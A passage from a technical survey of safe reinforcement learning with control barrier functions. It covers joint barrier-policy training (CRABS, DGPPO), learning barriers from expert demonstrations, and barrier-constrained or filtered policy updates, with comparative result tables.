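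A 2026 paper, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, computes the largest such set directly. It evaluates how soon the uncertain model would allow a violation for each state-action pair, and proves that the pairs with no possible violation under the best policy form the largest safe zone for that model.

In step 1, CRABS samples 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and takes one that keeps h at or above zero in all the predictions. If none does, it uses the certified policy's own action. Using that fallback too often would produce repetitive data, so CRABS explores close to a policy that is already roughly safe.

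Luo and Ma test CRABS on four tasks with two to four state variables. In three, the best rewards lie close to the safety limit. For example, one task rewards moving a cart as far as possible from the centre, but the cart must stay within 0.9 of the centre and its pole within about 11 degrees of vertical. In four runs per task, CRABS had no violations, while the four other methods had many, up to several hundred on some tasks. Even on the simplest pendulum task, the earlier safe-learning methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories.

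CRABS had no violations but gave up some reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received a penalty of 30 for each violation, finished with the highest reward on two of the four tasks. CRABS learned faster at first, which Luo and Ma attribute to its strict safety.

The count of zero violations also starts only after Luo and Ma had obtained an initial safe policy, which they did by running SAC for up to 100,000 steps and picking the first intermediate policy that was safe. On a real machine, that policy would have to come from another source. They offer no formal guarantee, since the five predictions only roughly represent the model's uncertainty, and they found that accurate models became much harder to learn as the number of state variables grew. The hardest task took about 60 hours per run, and more than half of that time went to the barrier.

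### Growing the safe set and improving the policy in turn

*Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023) uses recorded transitions instead of a dynamics model. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) summarises this line of work as learning a neural barrier function and constraining each policy update with a barrier condition that spans several steps. A trajectory can satisfy such a condition even if h falls too fast at one step and recovers later.

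Such methods replace the fixed weight η with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on safety that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once it complies. Yang and colleagues object that this slows training and lets reward and violations oscillate. Other methods enforce the full constraint from the first update. An untrained policy can't satisfy it, so these methods may not optimise reward until the policy complies, which produces overly conservative behaviour.

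In Yang and colleagues' feasible policy iteration, each update increases the return within the region of states where the current policy can stay safe, and postpones failure in other states until some of them become safe and join the region. For systems with finitely many states and known deterministic dynamics, they prove that the region never shrinks, the return inside it never falls, and the process converges to the best safe policy. In their experiments with neural networks, the method had no safety violations on low-dimensional tasks and fewer than other methods on high-dimensional ones.

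They can mark the region with the constraint decay function, which *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes. Its value is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the policy first violates a constraint and γ is a discount factor below 1. The value is 1 in a state that already violates the constraint and 0 if no violation ever follows. The function marks the boundary but is constant everywhere inside it, so it could not make a filter intervene earlier and more gently, as a lower λ does with an ordinary barrier.

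Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, build on feasible region iteration, a related method that uses this function to expand a policy's region towards the maximal safe set. They grade each violation by its size instead of only recording that it happened, which gives the policy a more informative signal. When the gradient that increases the return would also increase the predicted risk, they remove the conflicting parts of the return and safety gradients before adding them. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each such update increases the return and reduces the predicted risk.

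Hao and colleagues test this on an emergency-braking problem whose optimum they can compute. The learned policy is safe from every state they evaluated, and its performance is on average 1.05 per cent below the optimum. The other constrained methods fall further short or violate the constraints. This is unusually direct evidence that a jointly trained policy can be safe without losing much performance, although braking is a small problem.

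### Joint training with no nominal policy

All the multi-agent methods described so far need a nominal policy to imitate. DGPPO, which Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, needs neither a nominal policy nor known dynamics. It learns the policy by reinforcement learning and uses the policy's own worst future margin as the barrier, as So and colleagues did in continuous time.

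In each round, the agents run the policy twice. One run includes random variation to find which actions would lower the task cost. The other omits it and supplies the training targets for the barrier, because the worst future margin is defined for one fixed policy. Training then adjusts the policy to lower the task cost where an action satisfies the barrier condition, and to reduce the violation where it doesn't. It counts each violation separately, because a constraint on the average would let the margin in one state offset a violation in another.

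Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven tasks in three simulators, mostly with three agents. With the same settings throughout, it kept nearly all agents safe for whole runs and had the lowest task cost among the methods that were about as safe. The baselines, which used either a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier, achieved either safety or good performance, but not both, depending on the setting. On one task, the results held with five and seven agents, far fewer than the thousand agents in *GCBF+*.

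The decay rate λ mattered less than it does for a separate filter. At λ = 0 the policy was conservative and had a high cost, and at λ = 1.2, which breaks the invariance proof, it was unsafe. The tested values in between made no significant difference to cost or safety. This is probably because the barrier describes the policy's own future, so the trained policy satisfies the condition for every λ from 0 to 1. λ would then affect only which variations training accepts along the way.

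DGPPO still involves some trade-off between safety and task cost. A low fixed weight on violations left the policy less safe, while a high one slowed improvement in task cost. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with a low weight and double it halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through. The second run in each round also doubles the amount of simulation.

### One barrier per policy, or one for all?

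The main argument for designing the barrier separately is that it can be reused. A valid barrier can filter any policy, so a team can retrain the policy for a new task without changing the barrier.

In principle, a jointly trained barrier is just as reusable. The policy it was trained with supplies an admissible action at every state in the safe set, and CRABS depends on this when it explores with noisy actions. In practice, the barrier may be accurate only near the states that this policy visited. Luo and Ma certify only states close to the trajectories of current and past policies, to avoid using the network's capacity on states with little reward. If another policy has a different task, its route may lie outside the safe set.

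Reuse is even harder with many agents, because a drone's learned h reflects how its neighbours moved during training. If half of them switch to a new policy, actions that used to preserve the safe distance may no longer do so. Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism, that Qin and colleagues' method does not distinguish cooperative agents from obstacles. An agent that treats every neighbour as an obstacle becomes conservative, but it can collide with an obstacle that it treats as cooperative.

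The main argument for joint training is that it can give the policy foresight. A filter that looks only one step ahead can leave a vehicle stuck behind an obstacle, and Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlock among the open problems for barrier methods. Training a policy on the cost of the whole journey, as DGPPO does, favors going around the obstacle. However, joint training alone does not provide this foresight. The policy in *GCBF+* learns to imitate the filter, so wherever the filter would stop the vehicle, the policy is also trained to stand still.

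Two experiments show the value of learning the barrier, but not of learning it together with the policy. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier in CRABS with a hand-made one, rewards were low and violations frequent. When Zhang and colleagues did the same in DGPPO, on a task in which agents move an object together, the safety rate fell by about 15 per cent. But the hand-made function in DGPPO was the current safety margin, which generally isn't a valid barrier when actions have limits. A fairer test of joint training would learn a barrier from one policy, then freeze it and train a new policy under it, using the same total amount of data as joint training. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

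## Can a barrier be learned from expert trajectories?

Joint training needs new trajectories from a policy that is still learning, and some of these would end in a crash on a real machine. Recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or a well-tuned controller, avoid that risk. The expert already balances the task against safety, so a useful safe set should contain the states it visits. Its action in each state is also a good candidate for the admissible action that the barrier condition requires there. In some methods, the designer doesn't have to define the failure set. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which is hard to define formally, though good drivers avoid it.

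Learning a barrier from expert trajectories is difficult because a careful expert almost never visits an unsafe state. The constant function h = 1 is positive at every recorded state, and it satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) everywhere because it never changes. It would also label every collision safe, so a filter based on it would never intervene. Training therefore needs unsafe examples from another source.

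### Treating the edge of the data as unsafe

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) create the unsafe examples themselves. They draw a ball of radius ε around every recorded state and call the union of the balls D. The radius must be small enough to keep D outside the failure set. They then sample points from a thin layer N surrounding D and label them all unsafe, whether or not they really are. These points need no recorded actions, so nobody has to drive or fly into the layer to collect them.

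Training looks for the function h with the smallest norm that satisfies three constraints, each with a positive margin γ:

- h(x_i) ≥ γ_safe at the expert's states x_i, except those too close to N;
- h(x_i) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the points sampled from N;
- ḣ(x_i, u_i) + α(h(x_i)) ≥ γ_dyn at every recorded state x_i, where u_i is the expert's action.

The third constraint requires a model of the dynamics. It is stricter than the barrier condition, because the expert's own action must be admissible.

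The first constraint leaves out states near N because h needs some distance to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe. If h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance, that distance is at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h. Some states that the expert visited safely may therefore be outside the safe set.

The third constraint also affects what the expert should demonstrate. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the expert's action there must make h rise. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates such an action. Robey and colleagues therefore advise that demonstrations show how to move away from unsafe states.

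### From samples to the whole set

The constraints apply only at finitely many points. To extend them to the states in between, Robey and colleagues use the limit L_h on how fast h can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that every state in N lies within a distance ε̄ of an unsafe sample. Then for any x in N,

h(x) ≤ −γ_unsafe + L_h ε̄,

which is negative if ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h. By the same reasoning, h is at least zero in the ball around every expert state covered by the first constraint if ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h. The barrier condition holds throughout D if ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q, where L_q limits how fast the left-hand side of the third constraint changes with the state while the action stays fixed. When all three inequalities hold, the safe set lies inside D and h is a valid barrier function there.

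Scaling up h to raise the margins doesn't reduce the density of data needed. With a linear α, multiplying h by ten multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constants by ten, so the required spacing ε stays the same. For a region of width r with d state variables, the number of samples grows like (r/ε)^d. If the spacing is a tenth of the width, two variables require roughly a hundred samples and six require roughly a million. Expert data help because they concentrate on the part of the state space that the task uses.

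The optimisation is convex if α is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed features, because all three constraints are then linear in the weights. These constraints leave out the Lipschitz limits, so Robey and colleagues solve the problem, measure the solution's Lipschitz constants, and adjust the margins if the inequalities fail. If h is a neural network, the problem is nonconvex, and they replace the constraints with penalties like those Qin and colleagues use in joint training. Good bounds on a network's Lipschitz constants are also much harder to compute.

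Every condition is checked in an example with two state variables, where failure means that either variable exceeds 1. The expert's trajectories lie in a ring around the origin, with unsafe samples placed at radii 0.1 and 0.5. The samples are dense enough that the learned barrier function h is provably valid. But its safe set lies entirely between those two radii, although the nearest failure state is at a distance of 1. The safe set also excludes the origin, only because the expert never went there.

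Robey and colleagues propose omitting the unsafe labels from such a hole if the system cannot get from it to a failure state without crossing the safe set. A system that starts in the hole must enter the safe set before it can fail, and the filter then keeps it inside that set. This does not help with the harmless states beyond the outer edge.

### Aircraft flown by a program and by people

The larger experiment involves two aircraft, whose positions and headings make up six state variables. They must stay at least 0.5 apart, can fly at speeds between 0.1 and 1, and can turn at a rate of up to 1 in either direction. One set of demonstrations contains runs from 400 random starting states, generated by a planning controller. A closed-form barrier function that Squires, Pierpaoli and Egerstedt published in 2018 protects this controller. For the other set, people steered both aircraft in a browser-based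 simulator without help from a controller. Robey and colleagues trained a small neural network on each set, along with uniformly sampled safe and unsafe states.

In the test, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, so the nominal controller alone would have made them collide. Both learned barriers steered them apart from every starting position tested. The closed-form barrier also steered them apart but let them pass closer together, so the barrier learned from its trajectories was more cautious than the original.

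The paper doesn't report violation rates or the extra distance flown, so how much this caution reduces performance is unknown. The proof doesn't cover this experiment, since Robey and colleagues verify their density conditions only for the two-variable example.

### Uncertain dynamics and camera images

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the method to machines whose dynamics and state are known only approximately. A model F̂ + Ĝu predicts the rate of change of the state, with known limits Δ_F and Δ_G on the errors in F̂ and Ĝ. A second model estimates the state from a measurement such as a camera image, with an error of at most Δ_X. The barrier condition becomes

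∇h · (F̂ + Ĝu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) − CΔ_X ≥ 0,

where every term uses the estimated state. The third term allows for the worst error in the dynamics, and the fourth for the worst error in the state. C is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the rest of the expression can change with the state.

A simple example shows how the extra terms make the filter more conservative. Suppose a vehicle's action u is its velocity, the wall is at position p = 0, and h = p with α(h) = h. With perfect information, the filter requires u ≥ −p, so the vehicle can get arbitrarily close to the wall. Now suppose the true velocity may differ from u by up to 0.1 and the position estimate p̂ may be off by up to 0.05. The condition becomes u ≥ 0.15 − p̂. The vehicle then never passes p = 0, even if both errors take their worst values. If there are no errors, the filter stops it 0.15 short of the wall.

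When Δ_G is positive, stronger actions require a wider margin, which can exclude the hard braking or steering needed in an emergency. The density condition depends on the spacing of the samples plus the largest error in the state estimate, so even unlimited demonstrations cannot satisfy it if the sensor is too inaccurate.

Lindemann and colleagues also take the unsafe examples from the demonstrations themselves instead of sampling a layer around the data, which is difficult when the data have a complicated shape. For each recorded state, they list the k nearest other states, then count how many lists each state appears on. States at the edge of the data usually appear on fewer lists, so those with a count below a chosen threshold become the unsafe examples.

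They apply this to lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, where the expert is a standard controller with access to the full state. They set k to 200 and chose the threshold so that 40 per cent of the states the expert had passed through safely counted as boundary points, and so as examples of unsafe states.

### Inferring what the expert avoided

A state that is missing from the expert's trajectories may still be safe, since the expert may have had no reason to go there. Yang and Sibai therefore also use the nominal policy. If it would enter a region that the expert goes around, the region is probably unsafe. Their approach is a form of inverse constraint learning, which infers a hidden constraint from the difference between what an expert does and what would best achieve the task.

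The method needs the dynamics, the nominal policy and the demonstrations. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from those that the filtered nominal policy visits, then repeats these steps:

1. Simulate the nominal policy without a filter, and use the classifier to label each state safe or unsafe.
2. Train a barrier function on these labels.
3. Simulate the nominal policy with a filter based on this barrier.
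4. Retrain the classifier to separate the new states from the expert's.

The classifier has less to correct as the filtered policy becomes more like the expert. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, an ideal version of inverse constraint learning recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states would form the maximal safe set.

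To save time, most of the experiments use the barrier only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the simulation tries a grid of actions, rules out those that lead to a state the classifier labels unsafe, and takes the remaining action nearest to the nominal one.

The table compares the resulting filters with the boundary-point method of Lindemann and colleagues, and with a barrier trained on the true labels. Collision and success rates are in per cent.

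| Task | Boundary points: collisions | Boundary points: success | Inferred labels: collisions | Inferred labels: success | True labels: collisions | True labels: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its own velocity | 0 | 9.8 | 0 | 80.6 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 | 95.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 | 0 | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

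In the first task, the boundary-point filter prevents every collision but stops the robot from reaching its goal nine times out of ten, because it classifies part of the expert's route as unsafe. In the pendulum task, it mislabels states near the upright goal position.

Castañeda and colleagues (2023) proposed a third method, in-distribution barrier functions, which trains a policy to imitate the expert and then labels states unsafe if they follow from actions this policy would rarely take. Where recordings lie close together, such an action often leads to a state that the expert visited on another run, so the method labels the same region both safe and unsafe. Its filter had a collision rate of 2.8 per cent on the pendulum and 65.7 per cent on the quadrotor.

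Inferred labels worked better on all four tasks, but the quadrotor still crashed in 17.1 per cent of runs, against 1.5 per cent with true labels. Part of the gap comes from the shortcut of not retraining the barrier in every round. When Yang and Sibai retrained it each round, collisions fell to 9.3 per cent and success rose to 87.6 per cent, but training took about a quarter longer.

The tests also favour the method, because the demonstrations came from the same nominal policy that the method receives, corrected by a known barrier. The expert therefore departed from that policy only for safety. A human expert might also depart from it for comfort or out of habit, and the classifier would then label the avoided states unsafe. Results also depend strongly on the classifier threshold, which varied from 0.3 to 0.6 between tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing the threshold on validation data,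 but this requires someone who can recognise a failure.

### Lowering the barrier away from the data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, start with more information because their recordings include unsafe trajectories and every state has a label, except for a band around the obstacle that they leave out in one task. But the filter may take the system to states that the fixed data set doesn't cover, and a network can give those states a high h without any data to support it.

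To discourage this, they add a term to the usual penalties. From each safe state x they try random actions v, predict the next states x′_v with a learned model, and penalise

τ ln Σ_v exp(h(x′_v)/τ).

This is a smooth version of the maximum of h over the predicted states, and it approaches the true maximum as τ shrinks. The penalty lowers h at all the predicted states, while the other penalties raise it again near recorded safe states, so h stays low where there are no data. The barrier condition then makes the filter resist moves into those regions. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that lowers the estimated return of actions missing from the data.

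Two of the tests involve steering a robot past an obstacle, once with its position given and once with only camera images. The table shows percentages of runs, averaged over two nominal policies that imitate the recorded data, one trained on all the trajectories and the other on only the safe ones.

| Filter | Position given: collisions | Position given: reached goal | Camera: collisions | Camera: reached goal |
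|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 94.9 | 29.0 | 95.0 |
| Barrier without the new term | 0 | 94.5 | 11.0 | 73.0 |
| Conservative barrier | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 90.0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 1.7 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 97.0 |

When the position is given, the new term makes no real difference. With camera images, it removes the remaining collisions and lets more runs reach the goal. The camera results come from only 50 runs per policy, so they could have missed a collision rate of a few per cent. A run can also count as reaching the goal after a collision, which makes the unfiltered policies and the in-distribution barrier look better than they are.

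The other two tests use simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, which earn reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed limit. A cost of 1 means 20 time steps above the limit in an episode. Averaged over five nominal policies, the conservative barrier cut the cost on Swimmer from 1.49 to 0.59, so the filtered Swimmer still exceeded the limit for about 12 steps per episode, while the reward fell from 0.32 to 0.30. On Hopper, the cost fell from 0.74 to 0.31 and the reward from 0.29 to 0.28. Without the new term, the barrier raised the cost on Swimmer to 2.34, and the in-distribution barrier raised it to 5.1.

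Tabbara and Sibai also compare their filter with FISOR, which learns a complete policy from the same kind of data. FISOR had almost no violations but earned little reward (−0.08 on Swimmer and 0.08 on Hopper). A comparison with imitating only the safe trajectories is less favourable to the filter. Without a filter, the imitation policy had a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43 on Swimmer, and a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.57 on Hopper. Adding the conservative barrier improved that policy slightly on Swimmer but not on Hopper. If a data set contains enough good, safe trajectories, imitating them may provide most of the benefit.

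### Cautious experts and unfamiliar policies

An expert's balance between task and safety is useful only to a designer who wants the same balance. Suppose a driver never brakes harder than the weaker of the two brakes compared earlier allows. The recordings then contain no state in which the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s within a metre of the wall. If the barrier treats everything outside the recordings as unsafe, its filter starts braking a metre from the wall at that speed, however strong the vehicle's brakes are. More recordings of the same driver would not change this.

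Inverse constraint learning has the same weakness. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the expert departs from the nominal policy inside the true safe set, the learned set becomes too small. In their first task, the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle, and the classifier marked the empty space farther away as unsafe. The method can also use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint, which would cover more of the safe states.

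Reusing the barrier with a new nominal policy is as risky here as after joint training. A barrier learned from lane keeping, for example, could block an overtaking manoeuvre because no recording shows the car in the other lane. The policy also determines which of the barrier's errors matter, since the filter evaluates h only at the states and actions that come up. In Tabbara and Sibai's camera task, 58 per cent of runs with their filter reached the goal and 4 per cent collided when the nominal controller simply steered towards the goal. With a nominal policy that imitates safe trajectories, the figures were 94 per cent and zero. On Swimmer, the cost under the same type of filter ranged from 0.03 to 1.40, depending on the nominal policy.

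Data from several imperfect policies may make a better barrier than data from one expert, if the data cover more states and someone labels the mistakes. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*. They collect a fixed data set with several imperfect policies or by manual control, label a small part of it, and spread the labels to the rest by testing how much each unlabelled state differs from the labelled ones. They report that real robots avoiding moving obstacles moved more safely and less conservatively than with existing methods.

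## How does a barrier constrain policy updates in reinforcement learning?

A barrier function can guide a policy's training as well as correct its actions afterwards. During training, a filter can change each action before the machine executes it, so that exploration stays inside the safe set. A barrier term in the reward or loss can penalize inadmissible actions. A constraint on the update can rule out parameter changes that would break the barrier condition. The choice among these methods affects whether the policy itself learns the limit, and how well it performs when someone later adds or removes a filter.

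### Policy gradients and Lagrange multipliers

To explore, a policy in training picks its actions partly at random. Let π_θ(u|x) be the probability of action u in state x, where θ stands for the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The advantage A(x, u) is the expected return after taking u in x, minus the policy's average return from x. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, estimates the advantages, and moves θ in the direction of the average of

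A(x, u) ∇_θ log π_θ(u|x)

over the states and actions in those runs. Apart from the weights for discounting, this is the gradient of the expected return. Each step makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely.

The estimate is reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the data. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore limits how far one update may change the action probabilities, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) does something similar with a simpler formula. Neither limit depends on safety. If driving close to an obstacle increases reward, the updates make it more likely until crashes lower the average return.

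To see how to add a limit, suppose the action u is a vehicle's velocity, a wall lies in the negative direction, and the barrier condition currently requires u ≥ −1. The reward is −u, so it increases as the vehicle moves faster towards the wall.

A Lagrange multiplier ν replaces the limit with a penalty, and training maximises −u + ν(u + 1). If ν is below 1, speeding up adds more reward than penalty, so the vehicle breaks the limit and the algorithm raises ν. If ν is above 1, the vehicle drives more slowly than it has to, and the algorithm lowers ν. Reward and penalty balance at ν = 1, which is also the extra reward the vehicle would earn for each unit of speed added to the limit.

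### One speed limit, enforced in different ways

The table shows what the vehicle's policy learns to propose under different schemes, leaving out random exploration. The designer chooses the weight w, a positive number.

| Where the barrier acts | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | any u ≤ −1 | −1 |
| Penalty w(u + 1)² when u < −1, no filter | −1 − 1/(2w) | −1 − 1/(2w) |
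| Filter and the same penalty | −1 | −1 |
| Term w log(u + 1) added to the reward, no filter | −1 + w | −1 + w |
| Constraint on the update | −1 | −1 |

With the filter alone, all proposals at or below −1 earn the same reward, because the vehicle executes −1 for all of them. Random exploration sometimes produces proposals above −1, which earn less, so training keeps pushing the average proposal further below −1.

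A penalty without a filter leaves a violation of 1/(2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. The logarithm falls without bound as u approaches −1, so it instead keeps the vehicle a margin of w inside the limit. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) adds logarithmic terms of this kind to the objective for intelligent vehicles.

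Combining the filter and penalty gives the right answer for every w, but only without exploration noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average proposal settles beyond the limit when w is below about 0.63. With a larger w, it settles inside the limit, because keeping some distance from the limit reduces the penalties caused by noise.

### Exploring behind a filter

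In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to put a barrier filter between a learning policy and its machine. They assumed that engineers have a rough model of the machine and that the model's error depends only on the state. They estimated this error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near states the machine has visited and large elsewhere.

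The filter required the barrier condition to hold for every error within k standard deviations of the prediction. With k = 2, the interval covers the error in a single prediction with a probability of about 95 per cent, but the probability that it covers the error at every step of a long run can be much lower. The filter became less conservative as more data narrowed the intervals.

Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. The filter then accepted the smallest possible shortfall ε, so that

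h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x) − ε,

where x′ is the next state. Adding ε/λ to both sides gives the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/λ. If the shortfall never exceeds ε, h therefore stays above −ε/λ. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, it cannot fall below −0.2.

Cheng and colleagues also noticed that a plain filter gives training a poor starting point. Suppose the policy in the wall example proposes −2 and the filter adds 1. An update that starts from the policy's own output then adjusts it around −2, even though the vehicle took −1. To avoid this, they made each correction a permanent part of the policy. In each round, the proposal was the learned network's output plus the corrections from all earlier rounds, and the filter corrected that sum if necessary. In the example, the next round starts from −2 + 1 = −1, which needs no further correction.

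Computing the sum exactly would have meant storing every earlier network, so Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to predict it. This did not affect the safety argument, because the filter still checked the final action, but they lost a performance guarantee. With the exact sum and TRPO updates, they could bound how much worse each round's proposal might be than the policy run in the previous round.

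The first test used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, and a rough model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent. With the filter, the pendulum never left that range during training. Without a filter, TRPO and DDPG (a method that adjusts the policy using learned values of its actions) both violated the limit severely. In the first round, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range because the untrained policy kept pushing it outwards. By the last round, the policy balanced the pendulum upright and the filter was inactive.

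In the second test, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and earned reward for saving fuel. A soft penalty discouraged gaps below 3 metres, and the barrier enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. The filtered runs had no violations, while almost all runs without a filter had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter and ended with a higher reward. DDPG never found a good policy for this task, but with the filter it stayed safe. Both tests depend on a valid barrier function, which Cheng and colleagues assumed was available.

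### Constraining the update itself

A filter acts on one action at a time. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, put the barrier condition into the policy update instead. They used a version of the condition that spans several steps:

h(x_{k+m}) ≥ (1 − λ)^m h(x_k),

where m is the number of steps before an action can affect h. The condition comes from their earlier paper *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021), which imposed it once per plan instead of constraining every predicted step.

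This version allows simple choices of h. In the braking example, distance to the wall was not a barrier function because no acceleration can change the next position. The position two steps ahead depends on the acceleration, so m = 2. If the first m states are safe and the condition holds at every step, all later states are safe, because the condition guarantees that a state is safe whenever the state m steps earlier was safe.

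However, the machine may be unable to satisfy the condition. With λ = 0.3, a vehicle approaching the wall at velocity −1 may coast until it is 0.39 away. One step later, the condition requires an acceleration of about 5, but the mild brake can deliver only 0.5.

To apply the condition, Ma and colleagues used a model to predict m steps ahead and approximated the effect of a small parameter change Δθ as linear. If g is the gradient of the return, each update looks for the Δθ that

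- maximises g · Δθ,
- satisfies z + c · Δθ ≤ 0, and
- satisfies ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ.

Here z is the current policy's expected violation, which is negative when there is room to spare, and c is its gradient. The last line is the trust region, in which H measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. Lagrange multipliers ν and μ give the solution

Δθ = H⁻¹(g − νc)/μ.

The update follows the return gradient minus ν times the safety gradient, where ν is just large enough to satisfy the constraint. When the constraint is not binding, ν is zero and the update is an ordinary TRPO step.

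The two constraints can conflict. Suppose H is the identity matrix, c has length 1 and δ = 0.02, so a step can be at most √(2δ) = 0.2 long. One update can remove a violation of 0.1 and still move about 0.17 in directions that don't affect safety, but it cannot remove a violation of 0.3. When one update could not remove the violation, Ma and colleagues ignored the return and took the longest step the trust region allowed in the direction that reduces the violation.

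Too many of these recovery steps slow learning, so an added rule raises λ whenever the predicted violation exceeds a threshold. Raising λ loosens the condition, and the rule cannot tighten it again.

The method was tested on a simulated car crossing a busy six-lane intersection, a problem with 41 state variables. There were two baselines. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) uses a similar constrained step but has to learn the cost of violations from experience. The other baseline uses a model and constrains each of ten predicted steps. The violation measure in the table grows as the car moves further inside the safe distance from other vehicles.

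| Method | Average violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.646 | −0.735 |
| Ten-step constraints | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| Multi-step barrier, λ = 0.3 | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Multi-step barrier, λ starting at 0.1 | 0.169 | −1.052 |

With fixed λ, the barrier reduced violations by 24 per cent compared with the ten-step constraints, without lowering return. The two barrier versions also needed less experience, reaching given levels of return 3.36 times faster than the ten-step method.

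The adaptive version had the fewest violations but the lowest return. It also started from a stricter λ, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction in violations came from the adaptation. None of the methods eliminated violations, although Ma and colleagues write that their policy can learn without violating the actual constraints. The constraint applies to an expected value under an imperfect model, so single actions can still violate it.

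More recently, Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, used a policy that plans ahead at every step under a barrier condition. To improve performance, they used reinforcement learning to tune the planner together with the decay function, which limits how fast h may fall. In simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, this improved performance while the vehicle remained safe.

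### Meeting the filter only at deployment

Many designers train a policy without a filter and add one at deployment. The policy then controls a different system from the one it was trained on. It may keep driving the machine toward a limit while the filter keeps driving it back, which makes the machine shake.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how safety filtering affects performance. Their predictive filter uses a model to check that some sequence of actions leads to a region where the machine can stay safe. They argue that the same training methods work with barrier filters, which can be much faster to run.

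One method changes training in three ways. A safety filter corrects every action, the reward falls by a weight w times the squared size of the correction, and every run starts from a state that the filter can keep safe. For PPO, the training record must pair the action the policy proposed with the reward and next state that the filtered action produced, which makes the filter part of the environment.

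A simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a policy that followed it closely needed correction. The highest possible return was 250. Jerkiness is the rate of change of the drone's inputs, measured with the filter on.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
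| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The policy trained without the filter or a penalty lost about 10 per cent of its return when the filter was switched on. With the filter in training and w = 1, the filtered return was 7 per cent higher. But a small penalty for violations achieved most of that gain without the filter in training. The remaining gap of about 4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 across training runs and starting states.

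The advantage in training safety is much clearer. Violations fell from at least two thirds of all steps to about one in 450. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution. The fastest filtered policy also needed only a seventh as many steps as the fastest unfiltered one to reach 80 per cent of its final return. However, each step took roughly five times as long in simulation, so needing fewer steps matters mainly where experience is hard to collect.

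With w = 0.1 or w = 1, the policy came to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed when the filter was removed. This is probably because a weak penalty leaves the average proposal beyond the limit, as in the wall example. At w = 10 the return was the same with and without the filter, and at w = 100 the return was somewhat lower. Even so, every policy in the table violated constraints when it flew without the filter.

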